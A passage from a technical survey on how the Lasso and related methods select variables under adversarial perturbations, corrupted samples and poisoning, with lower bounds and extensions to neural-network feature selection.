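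The theorem also does not cover an adversary who sees the outcome noise. The proof assumes that the noise w is independent of the recorded inputs, but an attack that maximises the loss of the true model makes them dependent. In the example with σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, such an attack lowers both x₁ and x₂ by 0.1 when w is positive and raises them by 0.1 when it is negative. The perturbation has a variance of only 0.01, but the smallest λ that excludes x₃ is about 0.75, compared with 0.08 for independent noise of the same variance. The attack is much more effective because it lowers the covariances of x₁ and x₂ with y but not that of x₃.

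The journal version proves that existing deterministic attacks of this loss-maximising type, such as the fast gradient sign method, are easy to handle with a few samples. In the example, the naive Lasso recovers S on an infinite sample if λ lies between 0.75 and 0.92, but it selects x₃ with the small penalties that the classical theory recommends.

### Attacks on irrelevant variables

Attacks on variables that have no effect on the outcome raise the number of samples the Lasso needs, which Maurya and Honorio describe as counter-intuitive. The number rises because the Lasso has to reject every irrelevant variable, and an adversary can make one harder to reject.

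In their bounds, the effect comes from the scale of the perturbed variables. The sample size needed to preserve the slack is proportional to

$$\max_{j\in S}(\text{scale of }\tilde x_j)^2\;\max_{j\notin S}(\text{scale of }\tilde x_j)^2,$$

where the scale is roughly the standard deviation of the clean variable plus that of its perturbation. An irrelevant variable with a larger variance also has larger chance covariances with the noise, so λ has to be larger. If independent noise quadruples the variance of an irrelevant variable, that variable's covariance with the outcome noise doubles, and it takes four times as many samples to bring it back down.

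This effect disappears if the learner standardises the recorded variables. Dividing the noisy variable by its new standard deviation undoes the increase in the chance covariances and halves its covariance with the relevant variables. In the example, the left side of the irrepresentable condition would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Independent noise on an irrelevant variable therefore makes selection easier for a learner who standardises.

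Perturbations that copy the relevant variables are a more serious threat, because they reduce the slack η. Adding a(x₁ + x₂) to x₃ with a = 0.03 lowers η from 0.1 to 0.04. The required penalty is then 2.5 times as large, and compensating takes about six times as many samples, or 2.3 times as many if the learner standardises. At a = 0.05, η is zero and more samples no longer help.

For a given amount of perturbation to the relevant variables, an adversary makes q largest by varying the perturbation most in the direction of β\*, since this maximises the variance of $\Delta_S^\top\beta^*_S$. But Maurya and Honorio also note that spreading the perturbation over all directions of the relevant variables can help the learner, because it raises the smallest eigenvalue of these variables' covariance matrix and makes a unique solution easier to guarantee.

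### How small a perturbation has to be

*2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) studies independent noise that a learner deliberately adds to the inputs. The method fits the Lasso to many random half-samples at increasing noise levels and keeps the variables that the Lasso selects throughout. The analysis also applies to noise that was already in the data.

Averaged over noise of variance v in every entry, the squared-error loss becomes

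$$\frac1{2n}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \frac v2\|\beta\|_2^2 .$$

The naive Lasso thus behaves, on average, like an elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties. The corresponding irrepresentable condition is

$$\left|\Sigma_{jS}(\Sigma_{SS}+vI)^{-1}\left(\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S)+\frac v\lambda\,\beta^*_S\right)\right| < 1 .$$

At v = 0, this is the Lasso condition. As v grows, it approaches the requirement that the covariance between each irrelevant variable and the signal stay below λ. In the example with v = 0.25, the left side is 0.72 + 0.18/λ, as before.

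The left side changes continuously with v, so any condition that holds with slack still holds when the noise is small enough. But v must be small relative to λ as well as to the variance of the inputs. In the example, x₃ stays out only if v is at most 0.1λ/(0.9 − λ), which is about λ/9 for small penalties. With p = 1,000, n = 500 and $\lambda = \sqrt{\log p/n}$, the noise can have a standard deviation of at most 0.12. With 50,000 samples, the limit is 0.036. If the learner lowers λ at the usual rate, a larger sample makes selection more sensitive to a fixed amount of noise, because the noise is no longer negligible relative to the penalty.

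Noise can also repair a condition that fails on clean inputs. For uncorrelated relevant variables with unit variance, Nouraie and colleagues show that the expression inside the absolute value is

$$\frac{1}{1+v}\,\Sigma_{jS}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S) + \frac{v}{1+v}\,\frac{\Sigma_{jS}\,\beta^*_S}{\lambda},$$

a weighted average of the Lasso expression and the covariance with the signal divided by λ. Suppose an irrelevant variable has correlation −0.2 with a variable whose coefficient is 4, and correlation 0.65 with each of two variables whose coefficients are 0.5. The Lasso expression is 1.1, so the Lasso selects the irrelevant variable on clean inputs. The covariance with the signal is −0.15. At λ = 0.1, noise of variance 0.1 lowers the expression to 0.86, and the irrelevant variable stays out. At c = 0.55 in the three-variable example, this cannot happen, because both numbers in the average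 are positive and the second exceeds 1 at every λ that leaves any relevant variable in the model.

An adversary would choose neither random noise nor the helpful kind. For ℓ∞ perturbations of radius δ chosen with full knowledge of the data, including the noise, a cruder argument still gives a guarantee. It is a sketch, not a published theorem. Suppose the clean variables have mean square at most one and satisfy mutual incoherence in the sample with slack η. Changing every entry of X by at most δ changes every entry of the sample covariance matrix by at most 2δ + δ². The slack that remains is at least

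$$\tilde\eta = \eta - (2-\eta)\,s\,(2\delta+\delta^2)\,\tilde G,$$

where $\tilde G$ is the largest absolute row sum of the inverse sample covariance matrix of the recorded relevant variables. Let m be the mean absolute noise and $N = \|X^\top w\|_\infty/n + \delta m$, a bound on the covariance between the noise and any recorded variable. If $\tilde\eta$ is positive, the primal-dual witness shows that no irrelevant variable enters, whatever the adversary does, as long as

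$$\lambda > \frac{(2-\tilde\eta)\,N + (1+\delta)\,\delta\,\|\beta^*\|_1}{\tilde\eta} .$$

The relevant coefficients keep their signs if they exceed $\tilde G\left(\lambda + N + (1+\delta)\delta\|\beta^*\|_1\right)$ in absolute value.

Suppose η, $\tilde G$ and σ stay bounded in the appropriate directions, $\|\beta^*\|_1$ is bounded, and δ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The slack then remains positive once n is large compared with $s^2\log p$, and the penalty can go to zero at the usual rate. If the relevant coefficients are large enough, the probability of recovering S under all allowed perturbations simultaneously tends to one. This is selection consistency in the strong sense, but only for perturbations that shrink as the sample grows.

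The guarantee is weak for a fixed δ. In the example with σ = 1 and an infinite sample, it ensures that a penalty of λ = 0.3 recovers S under every perturbation of radius 0.005. At radius 0.01 it would require a penalty above 1, which removes every variable. The attacks described earlier do serious damage only at larger radii, so the largest radius at which selection still works lies between those the guarantee covers and those the attacks need.

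### Correcting for known noise

If the learner knows the covariance matrix of the noise, it can subtract the ridge term that the noise adds. Po-Ling Loh and Martin Wainwright proposed this correction in 2012. In the notation used here, it minimises

$$\frac1{2n}\|y-\tilde X\beta\|_2^2 - \frac12\,\beta^\top\Sigma_\Delta\,\beta + \lambda\|\beta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\beta\|_1\le R .$$

When the perturbation is independent of the clean inputs and the outcome noise, the first two terms have the same expectation as the squared-error loss on clean inputs. The constraint is necessary when p exceeds n, because the sample covariance matrix of the recorded inputs then has directions with zero variance. After $\Sigma_\Delta$ is subtracted, the loss curves downwards in those directions, so without the constraint the objective could fall indefinitely.

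Sørensen and colleagues analyse selection by this corrected Lasso. Its irrepresentable condition uses $\tilde\Sigma - \Sigma_\Delta$, which equals the clean covariance matrix Σ in the population. The second condition, on the structure of the errors, is no longer needed. In the example with v = 0.25, the corrected Lasso excludes x₃ at every λ, just as the ordinary Lasso does on clean inputs. It still fails at c = 0.55, because the correction removes only the effect of the noise, and the ordinary Lasso fails there even on clean inputs.

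Their theorem gives a positive lower bound on the probability of recovering the correct signs at finite n, even when p exceeds n. It also shows that this probability tends to one under the same kind of shrinking penalty as for the naive Lasso. The loss is not convex, but the result applies to any local optimum. Loh and Wainwright had already shown that, under restricted eigenvalue conditions, a simple projected gradient method ends up close to the global optima.

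In 2017, Abhirup Datta and Hui Zou proposed a different method, CoCoLasso. It replaces the corrected covariance matrix with a nearby one that has no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex again. It also requires a known or estimated noise covariance.

An error in this estimate leaves some of the bias. If the true noise variance in the example is 0.25 and the learner subtracts 0.20, the remaining 0.05 acts like uncorrected noise, and excluding x₃ requires a λ of at least 0.30. If the learner subtracts 0.30 instead, a λ of 0.024 is enough, because overcorrecting makes the residual link negative, which counteracts the positive contribution from the penalty. The comparison could be different with other signs and correlations.

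The correction requires $\Sigma_\Delta$, which an adversary will not disclose. If the perturbation depends on the inputs, knowing $\Sigma_\Delta$ would not be enough, because the learner would also need the covariance between the perturbation and the clean inputs. For example, when the adversary adds a(x₁ + x₂) to x₃, the only nonzero entry of $\Sigma_\Delta$ is the variance of that perturbation, 2a². Subtracting it changes the variance of x₃ but not its covariances with x₁ and x₂, so the irrepresentable condition still fails when a exceeds 0.05.

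The matrix uncertainty selector, which Mathieu Rosenbaum and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced in 2010, requires only a bound on the size of the perturbation, which a known attack radius provides. It modifies the Dantzig selector, a close relative of the Lasso, by allowing each variable a larger covariance with the residual when the coefficients are large.

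## Lower bounds, corrupted samples and constructed attacks

The theorems so far give sufficient conditions. If a proof for the Lasso uses $s^2\log p$ samples, a better proof might use fewer, and so might a different method. A lower bound rules this out for every method, however much computing time it has. The usual proof constructs two problems that have different answers but produce the same or nearly the same data. Any method must then be wrong about half the time on at least one of them. The bound applies to the hardest problems in a class, so a particular problem may still be easier.

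### Estimating the robust target

Xing and colleagues, who derived the thresholds δ₁ and δ₂ for ℓ2 attacks without noise, also bound how accurately any method can estimate the robust target $\beta_\delta$. They assume Gaussian inputs, eigenvalues of Σ that stay away from zero and infinity, $\|\beta^*\|_2 \le R$, and noise that is not much larger than the signal. For a dense β\* and p well below n, the worst-case squared error $\|\hat\beta-\beta_\delta\|_2^2$ of any method is on average at least a constant times

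$$\frac{p\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{pR^2}{n}.$$

For a sparse β\* they also assume that covariances fade with distance: the absolute covariances between one variable and all those more than k positions away sum to at most $Mk^{-\alpha}$. The lower bound is then a constant times

$$\frac{s\sigma^2\,(1+\log(p/s))}{n} + R^2\,n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}.$$

The first term in each bound is the usual error in estimating β\* from noisy outcomes. The second term remains when σ = 0, even though ordinary regression can then recover β\* exactly from enough samples. It remains because the robust target also depends on Σ, which is still unknown when the outcomes have no noise.

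One variable is enough to see this. Let the true coefficient be 1, the input variance v and the radius δ = 1. Between the two thresholds, the noise-free target is

$$\beta_\delta = \frac{v - \gamma\delta\sqrt v}{v - 2\gamma\delta\sqrt v + \delta^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{2/\pi},$$

which is 0.50 for v = 1 and 0.62 for v = 1.1. An estimate of v from 200 samples has a standard error of 0.1. Somebody who knew the coefficient exactly would therefore still typically miss the target by about 0.12.

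The paper states that the lower bound is positive without noise whenever δ > 0, but its theorems prove this only for some δ. Without noise, the bound cannot be positive for small δ, because the target is then β\* and a method that recovers β\* exactly has zero error.

Results for unlabelled data (inputs without outcomes) support this explanation. When $n_1$ unlabelled samples are added, Xing and colleagues replace $n$ with $n + n_1$ in the second term of each bound and leave the first unchanged. In the one-variable example, 19,800 unlabelled inputs would reduce the typical error from 0.12 to about 0.012.

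### How the two-stage estimator reaches the sparse rate

The accuracy of the two-stage estimator described earlier depends on its first-stage estimates of β\* and Σ. The Lasso estimate of a sparse β\* has a squared error of order $\sigma^2 s\log p/n$. To estimate Σ, Xing and colleagues shrink the sample covariances of distant variables towards zero, using a method that Tony Cai, Cun-Hui Zhang and Harrison Zhou published in 2010.

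Between the two thresholds, the target varies smoothly with β\* and Σ. To first order, the final error is therefore a linear combination of the two first-stage errors, and the squared error is of order

$$\frac{s\sigma^2\log p}{n} + \sigma_y^2\,n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the outcome. This matches the lower bound up to a constant if p is larger than some power of s above one. The stated rate leaves out a term of order $\|\beta^*\|_2^2\log p/n$ from the covariance estimator, which can matter when log p exceeds $n^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$ and there is little noise.

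Suppose n = 10,000, p = 1,000, s = 10, σ = 1, R² = 10 and α = 1. With all constants set to one, the two terms of the sparse lower bound are 0.006 and 0.022. At n = 1,000,000 they are 0.00006 and 0.001. Estimating Σ, which produces the second term, is the harder part, and its share of the bound grows with n. An unstructured sample covariance matrix would contribute an error of order $pR^2/n$, which is 1 at n = 10,000, so a sparse β\* is of limited help if Σ has no structure to exploit.

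### Hiding a relevant variable from every method

Maurya and Honorio derive a necessary condition for any algorithm to recover the support from corrupted training inputs, and they report that it corroborates their findings for the Lasso. A direct construction, not taken from their paper, shows how small a perturbation can make support recovery fail.

Let the s relevant variables be independent Gaussians with unit variance, each with a coefficient of one. The adversary picks one of them, x₁, and adds $x_1/(s-1)$ to each of the others. The other s − 1 recorded variables now sum to the same value as all s true ones, so

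$$y = \sum_{k=2}^{s}\tilde x_k + w .$$

The variable x₁ no longer appears in the equation. The recorded data have exactly the distribution they would have if x₁ were irrelevant and the clean inputs were slightly correlated. No method can tell these two cases apart at any sample size unless it is given the covariance matrix of the clean inputs. With s = 101, the perturbation has a standard deviation of 0.01 and stays within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 for 99.7 per cent of the samples.

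The attack is still possible when the covariance matrix is known, but it requires larger perturbations. The adversary can rotate x₁ and the sum of the other relevant variables so that the recorded inputs are again independent with unit variance, while y depends only on the recorded values of the other s − 1. For s = 101, this moves x₁ by about 0.1 standard deviations and each of the others by about 0.01.

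The sufficiency theorem for the Lasso is consistent with this. In the first attack, the covariance b that sets the theorem's minimum penalty is 1, which is as large as the coefficients themselves, so the theorem does not guarantee their recovery. The guarantee sketched earlier for a fully informed ℓ∞ adversary allowed a radius of order 1/s. When the relevant coefficients are equal and the covariance matrix is unknown, no method can tolerate a radius that exceeds this order by more than a logarithmic factor.

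### When the signal and noise may depend on the design

A different kind of adversary leaves the inputs alone but chooses the coefficients and the noise after seeing them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, compare two models:

- In the oblivious model, β\* and the noise w are chosen independently of the input matrix X.
- In the adaptive model, both may depend on X in any way.

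The second model also covers situations without an adversary. For example, a larger algorithm may reuse the same X for many regressions and choose each new problem based on earlier results.

In both models, the noise level is $\nu = \|X^\top w\|_\infty/n$, the largest absolute sample covariance between the noise $w$ and any variable. The learner has to recover S when every relevant coefficient exceeds a constant times ν, or estimate every coefficient to within a constant times ν. The inputs are independent with unit variance.

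In the oblivious model, about $s\log p$ samples are enough. The algorithm splits the data into three parts. It runs iterative hard thresholding on the first part, alternating gradient steps with setting all but the $s$ largest coefficients to zero. It then uses the second part to compute each variable's covariance with the residual, and keeps the variables whose covariance is above a threshold. Finally, it runs least squares on the third part with those variables. For general noise, the guaranteed error can exceed $\nu$ by a logarithmic factor.

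Using fresh data in the second part keeps the variables from interfering with one another. The error remaining after the first stage has Euclidean length of order $\sqrt s\,\nu$. A variable's chance covariance with the signal in this error is of order $\sqrt s\,\nu\sqrt{\log p/n}$, because the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. This covariance is below $\nu$ once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $s\log p$.

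In the adaptive model, the interference terms need not cancel. If s errors of size ν are multiplied by s sample correlations of size $1/\sqrt n$ and all the products have the same sign, the total interference is $s\nu/\sqrt n$, which is below ν only if n exceeds s². Chen and colleagues show that iterative hard thresholding solves the estimation problem with about $s^2\log p$ samples, and that no algorithm solves it reliably when n is much smaller than s².

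The lower bound starts from a coefficient vector that is large but almost invisible. Choose signs u for the variables in a set S and let $v_S = \hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}u$, with zeros elsewhere. The vector Xv then has a covariance of exactly ±1 with every variable in S, and typically of order one at most with the others. If u matches the signs in row j of the inverse matrix, $v_j$ is the sum of that row's absolute values, roughly

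$$1 + 0.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

when n is much larger than s. For s = 100, this sum is about 4 at n = 1,000 and 1.25 at n = 100,000.

Two problems can now share the same outcomes:

| | Coefficient of $x_j$ | Other coefficients in S | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 0 | K | Xv/2 |
| Second problem | $v_j$ | $K + v_i$ | −Xv/2 |

For large K, every nonzero coefficient in both problems is well above the noise level once $s/\sqrt n$ is large. But $x_j$ is relevant in only one of the problems, and no method can determine which from X and y.

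Unlike this version, the published proof puts all the noise into one problem and none into the other. This works for estimation but gives too strong a result for selection. A problem without noise allows arbitrarily small relevant coefficients, and the two problems would then be indistinguishable at every n, although a learner who knew the noise level could tell them apart immediately. Splitting the noise equally between the problems repairs the argument, and even a learner who knows the noise level still needs about s² samples.

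Chen and colleagues also compare their oblivious algorithm with an error bound for the Lasso. That bound includes λ times the largest absolute row sum of $\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, so it is larger than the optimal error when n is much smaller than s². But the Lasso may do better than the bound. If it finds the right signs, its shrinkage is $\lambda\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S)$, and when those signs are fixed in advance, most of the terms in each row's sum cancel. With s = 100 and n = 1,000, a typical entry is about 1.1λ, give or take 0.4λ, compared with about 4λ in the bound. This agrees with Wainwright's result that, for independent Gaussian inputs, the Lasso can select the correct variables with about 2s log p samples.

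The case between these two models, in which β\* may depend on X but the noise may not, remains open. Chen and colleagues solve selection in this case with about $s\log s\log p$ samples if the learner can take new measurements with chosen variables switched off. An engineer who designs the measurements might be able to do this, but someone analysing existing patient records could not. Each round of their method finds enough relevant variables to reduce the Euclidean length of the undiscovered signal by at least 5 per cent, and adds at most order $s$ irrelevant ones.

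### Whether this explains the s² for corrupted inputs

Maurya and Honorio's theorem for corrupted inputs also requires about $s^2\log p$ samples, but the adaptive lower bound does not explain this requirement. Since $\beta^*$ is fixed in their model and each perturbation depends only on its own sample, the combined noise $w_i - \Delta_i^\top\beta^*$ is independent across samples. The invisible vector $v$ comes from the covariance matrix of the whole sample, which an adversary working on one sample at a time does not know.

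The resemblance arises because both arguments add up $s$ errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ as if all their signs agreed. In the adaptive model someone can make the signs agree, whereas the proof for corrupted inputs only allows for the possibility that they do.

A sharper proof could probably use the cancellation. The following is a sketch for perturbed inputs that are sub-Gaussian in every direction, ignoring the slack η. Let $r_j$ be the part of the recorded variable $\tilde x_j$ that the recorded relevant variables do not explain in the population. When the signs z are right, the sampling error in the irrepresentable condition is

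$$\frac1n\, r_j^\top\tilde X_S\,\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}z ,$$

where $\hat\Sigma_{SS}$ is computed from the recorded inputs. With the population covariance matrix in place of $\hat\Sigma_{SS}$, this is an average of n independent terms and has order $\sqrt{s\log p/n}$. The replacement itself costs at most order $\sqrt s\,(s+\log p)/n$. Both are small once n is large compared with $s\log p + s^{3/2}$, which is fewer than $s^2\log p$ samples.

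An adversary who sees the whole data set before perturbing it is closer to the adaptive model, and s² might be necessary in that case. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues does not prove this, because their adversary sets the noise directly, while an adversary with a limited radius would have to produce it through small changes to the inputs.

### Rewriting a fraction of the samples

Some adversaries can replace only a few samples, but with arbitrary inputs and outcomes. The ordinary Lasso has no protection against this. An irrelevant variable enters when its covariance with the residual exceeds λ, and each sample contributes the product of its input and its residual, divided by n. With n = 500 and λ = 0.1, a single sample with an input and a residual of about 7.1 is enough to bring in an irrelevant variable, ignoring chance covariances in the other samples.

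Discarding extreme values does not solve the problem. If no input or residual may exceed 3, six corrupted samples out of 500 have the same effect. The fraction of samples that must be corrupted is λ/9, which falls as the number of samples grows if λ shrinks at the usual rate.

If only the outcomes can be corrupted, a standard remedy gives each sample its own error term and penalises the sum of the terms' absolute values. Minimising over these terms turns squared error into the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large residuals. This limits the influence of a false outcome but not of a false input, because a sample's contribution is still proportional to $x_{ij}$.

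Yudong Chen, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor addressed corrupted inputs in 2013 with the trimmed inner product. To measure the covariance between a variable and the outcome, their method multiplies the two values in each sample, discards the largest products in absolute value, and adds up the rest. The number discarded equals the assumed maximum number of corrupted samples. They used the trimmed inner product in place of the ordinary one in the Lasso, the Dantzig selector, and a rule that keeps the variables with the largest covariances.

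Trimming works because a corrupted product can survive only if it is no larger than the largest clean one. Let ε be the corrupted fraction and Q the largest clean product. Corrupted products that survive and clean products that are lost change the average by at most about 2εQ. For s independent relevant variables with equal coefficients and moderate noise, Q is of order $\sqrt s\log p$ times the size of one coefficient, if n is at most a power of p. The rule based on covariances therefore tolerates a fraction of order

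$$\frac{1}{\sqrt s\,\log p}.$$

With n = 5,000, p = 1,000, s = 10, coefficients of one and σ = 1, this rough calculation covers fewer than 20 corrupted samples.

Chen, Caramanis and Mannor also show that brute force can fail. Suppose a learner has n clean samples and n₁ corrupted ones, and searches for the n samples and s variables with the smallest squared error. The adversary can give each corrupted sample an enormous value of one irrelevant variable, zeros elsewhere, and an outcome that is a tiny multiple of the enormous value. A model that uses this variable instead of the weakest relevant one fits the corrupted samples exactly and can discard n₁ clean ones. With independent inputs, it beats the true model once n₁/n exceeds about

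$$\frac{\beta_{\min}^2}{\beta_{\min}^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta_{\min}$ is the smallest relevant coefficient. For $\beta_{\min} = 0.1$ and σ = 1, one per cent is enough.

Corruption also limits every method's ability to detect small coefficients. Suppose an adversary replaces each sample with probability ε, and two models differ only in whether one independent variable has a coefficient of zero or h. For small h, the total variation distance between their data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event, is about $h/(\pi\sigma)$. If this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), the adversary can make the corrupted data have the same distribution under both models. A coefficient below about πεσ, or 0.03σ at ε = 0.01, can therefore go undetected at any sample size.

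Chao Gao showed in 2017 that an estimator can reach this order, with a squared error of order $\sigma^2(s\log(p/s)/n + \varepsilon^2)$, but there is no known efficient way to compute it. In 2018 Liu Liu, Yanyao Shen, Tianyang Li and Caramanis gave a polynomial-time method for independent inputs that tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted samples and needs about $s^2\log p$ samples. The $s^2$ factor here is computational, because the method searches for sparse directions in which outliers distort the covariance, and the efficient relaxation it uses for this search needs about $s^2$ samples.

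### Attacks constructed against the Lasso

Researchers have also searched for damaging changes to specific data sets. The search has two levels, since the Lasso must be solved again for each candidate change to see which variables it selects. Huang Xiao, Battista Biggio and colleagues (2015) added samples to malware-detection data, choosing them to increase the fitted model's loss. With fewer than 5 per cent poisoned samples, the Lasso's selection became almost random. Fuwei Li, Lifeng Lai and Shuguang Cui (2020) targeted the selected variables directly. Their adversary sees the whole data set and modifies the outcomes or the inputs, using gradients from a smoothed version of the Lasso problem.

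For changes to the outcomes, the optimality conditions show how much is necessary. To bring in an irrelevant variable without disturbing the relevant coefficients, the cheapest change is proportional to the part of that variable that the relevant ones do not explain. If this part has variance $v_j$ and the left side of the irrepresentable condition is $1-\eta_j$, the root-mean-square change per outcome is

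$$\frac{\eta_j\lambda}{\sqrt{v_j}} .$$

In the three-variable example with c = 0.45, λ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is 0.013, less than one per cent of the outcome's standard deviation. Removing x₁ while leaving the rest of the model unchanged takes 0.9. Causing a false inclusion therefore takes a much smaller perturbation than causing the omission of a strong variable, and the perturbation needed for a false inclusion gets even smaller as λ shrinks.

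A successful attack proves that the Lasso fails on that data set at that λ, against an adversary with that knowledge and budget. The attacker's optimization problem is not convex, so the search can stop at a local optimum. It might therefore miss a smaller change that also works, and a failed search does not prove that the data are safe.

No method could detect the change of 0.013 from the data alone, because it produces exactly the outcomes that a clean model with coefficients of about (0.992, 0.992, 0.017) would have produced, and selecting x₃ is correct in that model. The six samples with inputs and residuals of 3 instead exploit a weakness of the Lasso. If their other inputs are zero, a trimmed covariance would discard most of these samples, and the irrelevant variable would probably stay out.

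## Theory for over-parameterised neural networks

In a linear model, a variable's coefficient shows whether the model uses it, but a neural network has no such coefficient. The network passes the inputs through layers of hidden nodes, each of which forms a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a nonlinear function, the activation. Many different sets of weights give the same predictions, so we must redefine the support before we can ask whether training recovers it.

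### Support as the set of inputs a function uses

Suppose a network for the three-variable example has two hidden nodes, which compute tanh(x₁ + x₂) and tanh(x₃) and have output weights 1 and 0. The variable x₃ has a nonzero weight in the hidden layer, but the predictions don't depend on it. Two nodes that both compute tanh(x₁ + x₃) also have no effect if their output weights are 1 and −1, because they cancel. The support S therefore has to be a property of the function, and a variable belongs to S if changing its value can change the output.

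*Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) starts with networks that have one hidden layer and the tanh activation. If such a network has no redundant nodes, only two operations leave its function unchanged: swapping nodes, and flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a node. With five hidden nodes, this gives 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 equivalent sets of weights. All of these sets connect the same inputs to the hidden layer, so a variable is irrelevant exactly when all its first-layer weights are zero. But the result requires the trained network to have exactly as many nodes as the smallest network that represents the true function, which rules out over-parameterised networks.

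When a network has redundant nodes, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same function. But if a set of weights gives the true function, setting all first-layer weights of an irrelevant variable to zero leaves the function unchanged. So at least one of the equivalent networks has exactly the relevant variables S as its connected inputs, and a penalty can favour it.

### Selection in a fixed network without an attack

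Let $W_j$ contain the first-layer weights of input j. The group Lasso adds $\lambda\sum_j\|W_j\|_2$ to the training loss, so it keeps or drops all the weights of an input together. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, use it as the first of two steps. The second step trains again with the penalty

$$\lambda'\sum_{j=1}^p\frac{\|W_j\|_2}{\|\hat W_j\|_2^{\,r}}, \qquad r > 0,$$

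where $\hat W_j$ is the estimate from the first step. This is the network version of the adaptive Lasso. The theorem says that the second step selects exactly S with probability tending to one, under these assumptions:

- A network of the trained architecture generated the data, with bounded weights and Gaussian noise.
- The activations are analytic, which includes tanh but excludes the ReLU, max(u, 0).
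- The inputs have a positive, continuous density on a bounded region.
- The number of inputs and the network stay fixed as n grows.
- Each step finds the global minimum of its objective, which is not convex.

When the trained network is larger than necessary, the best sets of weights can form continuous families rather than isolated points, so the usual quadratic approximation around a minimum fails. Dinh and Ho instead use an inequality for analytic functions, which bounds the excess risk from below by a constant times $d^k$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest best set of weights. In regular problems $k$ is 2, and redundancy can make it larger. With $n$ samples, the first-step weights of irrelevant inputs shrink roughly like $n^{-1/(4(k-1))}$. At a million samples this factor is 0.03 for $k = 2$ and 0.32 for $k = 4$, so the guaranteed convergence can be very slow.

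The theorem requires λ′ to shrink more slowly than a power of n that depends on k, and k is unknown for a real network. The proof also needs λ′ to go to zero, but the theorem's statement omits this condition. A penalty of order 1/log n satisfies both requirements for any k.

In the second step, removing an irrelevant input raises the training loss by at most $M\|W_j\|_2$, where M is a constant, and lowers the penalty by $\lambda'\|W_j\|_2/\|\hat W_j\|_2^{\,r}$. The input can stay only if $\lambda'/\|\hat W_j\|_2^{\,r}$ is at most M, but this ratio grows without limit. The argument doesn't use the correlations between inputs, so the theorem needs no irrepresentable condition. If the inputs are restricted to a bounded region, the theorem covers c = 0.55 as well as c = 0.45.

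In a simulation with 50 inputs, ten of them relevant, and 5,000 samples, the two-step method found the exact support in 63 of 100 runs. The group Lasso alone never did, because it kept irrelevant inputs. The network had three hidden layers of 20 nodes and about 1,900 weights, so even here there were more samples than parameters.

Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, explain that, as in the linear case, the group Lasso shrinks the relevant weights too much and irrelevant variables compensate. They replace the group Lasso with a concave penalty on the same groups. Dinh and Ho leave open whether the group Lasso is inconsistent for networks.

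Their argument for the second step also seems to hold under an attack at prediction time, though what follows is a sketch, not a published theorem. If the first step uses clean data and the second uses the adversarial loss, then for bounded perturbations, removing input $j$ still changes that loss by at most a constant times $\|W_j\|_2$. The second step therefore removes every irrelevant input, even at a fixed radius δ. If δ goes to zero, the adversarial loss approaches the ordinary one uniformly over the bounded weights, so the second step keeps the relevant inputs. At a fixed δ, it keeps them all only if the best robust network restricted to S uses all of them. This would be a network counterpart of Xie and Huo's adaptive adversarial training, with the same restriction to a fixed number of variables.

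### More inputs than samples

Two more recent papers study high-dimensional inputs, again without an adversary. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, put a p × p matrix B in front of a network g, so the prediction is g(Bx). A group penalty on the rows of B removes combinations of inputs, another on the columns removes individual inputs, and a third penalty makes the weights of g sparse. The theorem allows log p to grow as a power of n with exponent below one, and the number of network parameters to grow exponentially with n.

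The paper's claim of selection consistency is weaker than it sounds, because the definition only requires the correct numbers of nonzero rows, nonzero columns and nonzero network weights. An estimate could satisfy it while selecting the wrong variables. One of the conditions also concerns the estimate itself, requiring the smallest of the three penalties on superfluous weights to be either zero or above a threshold of order at least $1/\sqrt n$.

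A similar condition in the linear model would rule out the Lasso's failure by assumption. At c = 0.55, the coefficient of x₃ is about 0.25λ, so its penalty is about 0.25λ². With the usual λ, this penalty is of order (log p)/n, far below $1/\sqrt n$.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid training altogether. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, they average

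$$y_i\left(\Sigma^{-1}x_ix_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma^{-1}\right)$$

over the samples. By a formula due to Charles Stein, the expectation of this matrix equals the expected matrix of second derivatives of the regression function. An irrelevant variable has a row of zeros in it, however strongly it correlates with the relevant ones. The method takes the leading eigenvectors and keeps the variables with large entries. It needs a sample size of order p², or s log p with a preliminary screening step and Gaussian inputs.

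The theorem requires the expected second derivatives with respect to the first-layer sums to form an invertible matrix. A linear function has no second derivatives, so for y = x₁ + x₂ + w the expected matrix is zero and the method finds neither variable. For y = x₁x₂ with independent inputs, it finds both variables, which the Lasso would miss because neither correlates with y. The result therefore complements the linear theory but does not include it as a special case.

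### Two-layer networks that stay close to linear

Xing and colleagues do study networks under attack, in the same paper that proves the interpolation failure of ℓ2 adversarial training for linear models. Their network has h hidden nodes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{k=1}^h a_k\,\varphi(x^\top\theta_k).$$

Training changes only the first-layer weights $\theta_k$, which start at or near zero, while the output weights $a_k$ stay fixed. This regime is usually called lazy training because each weight has to move very little. The data come from a linear model with Gaussian inputs.

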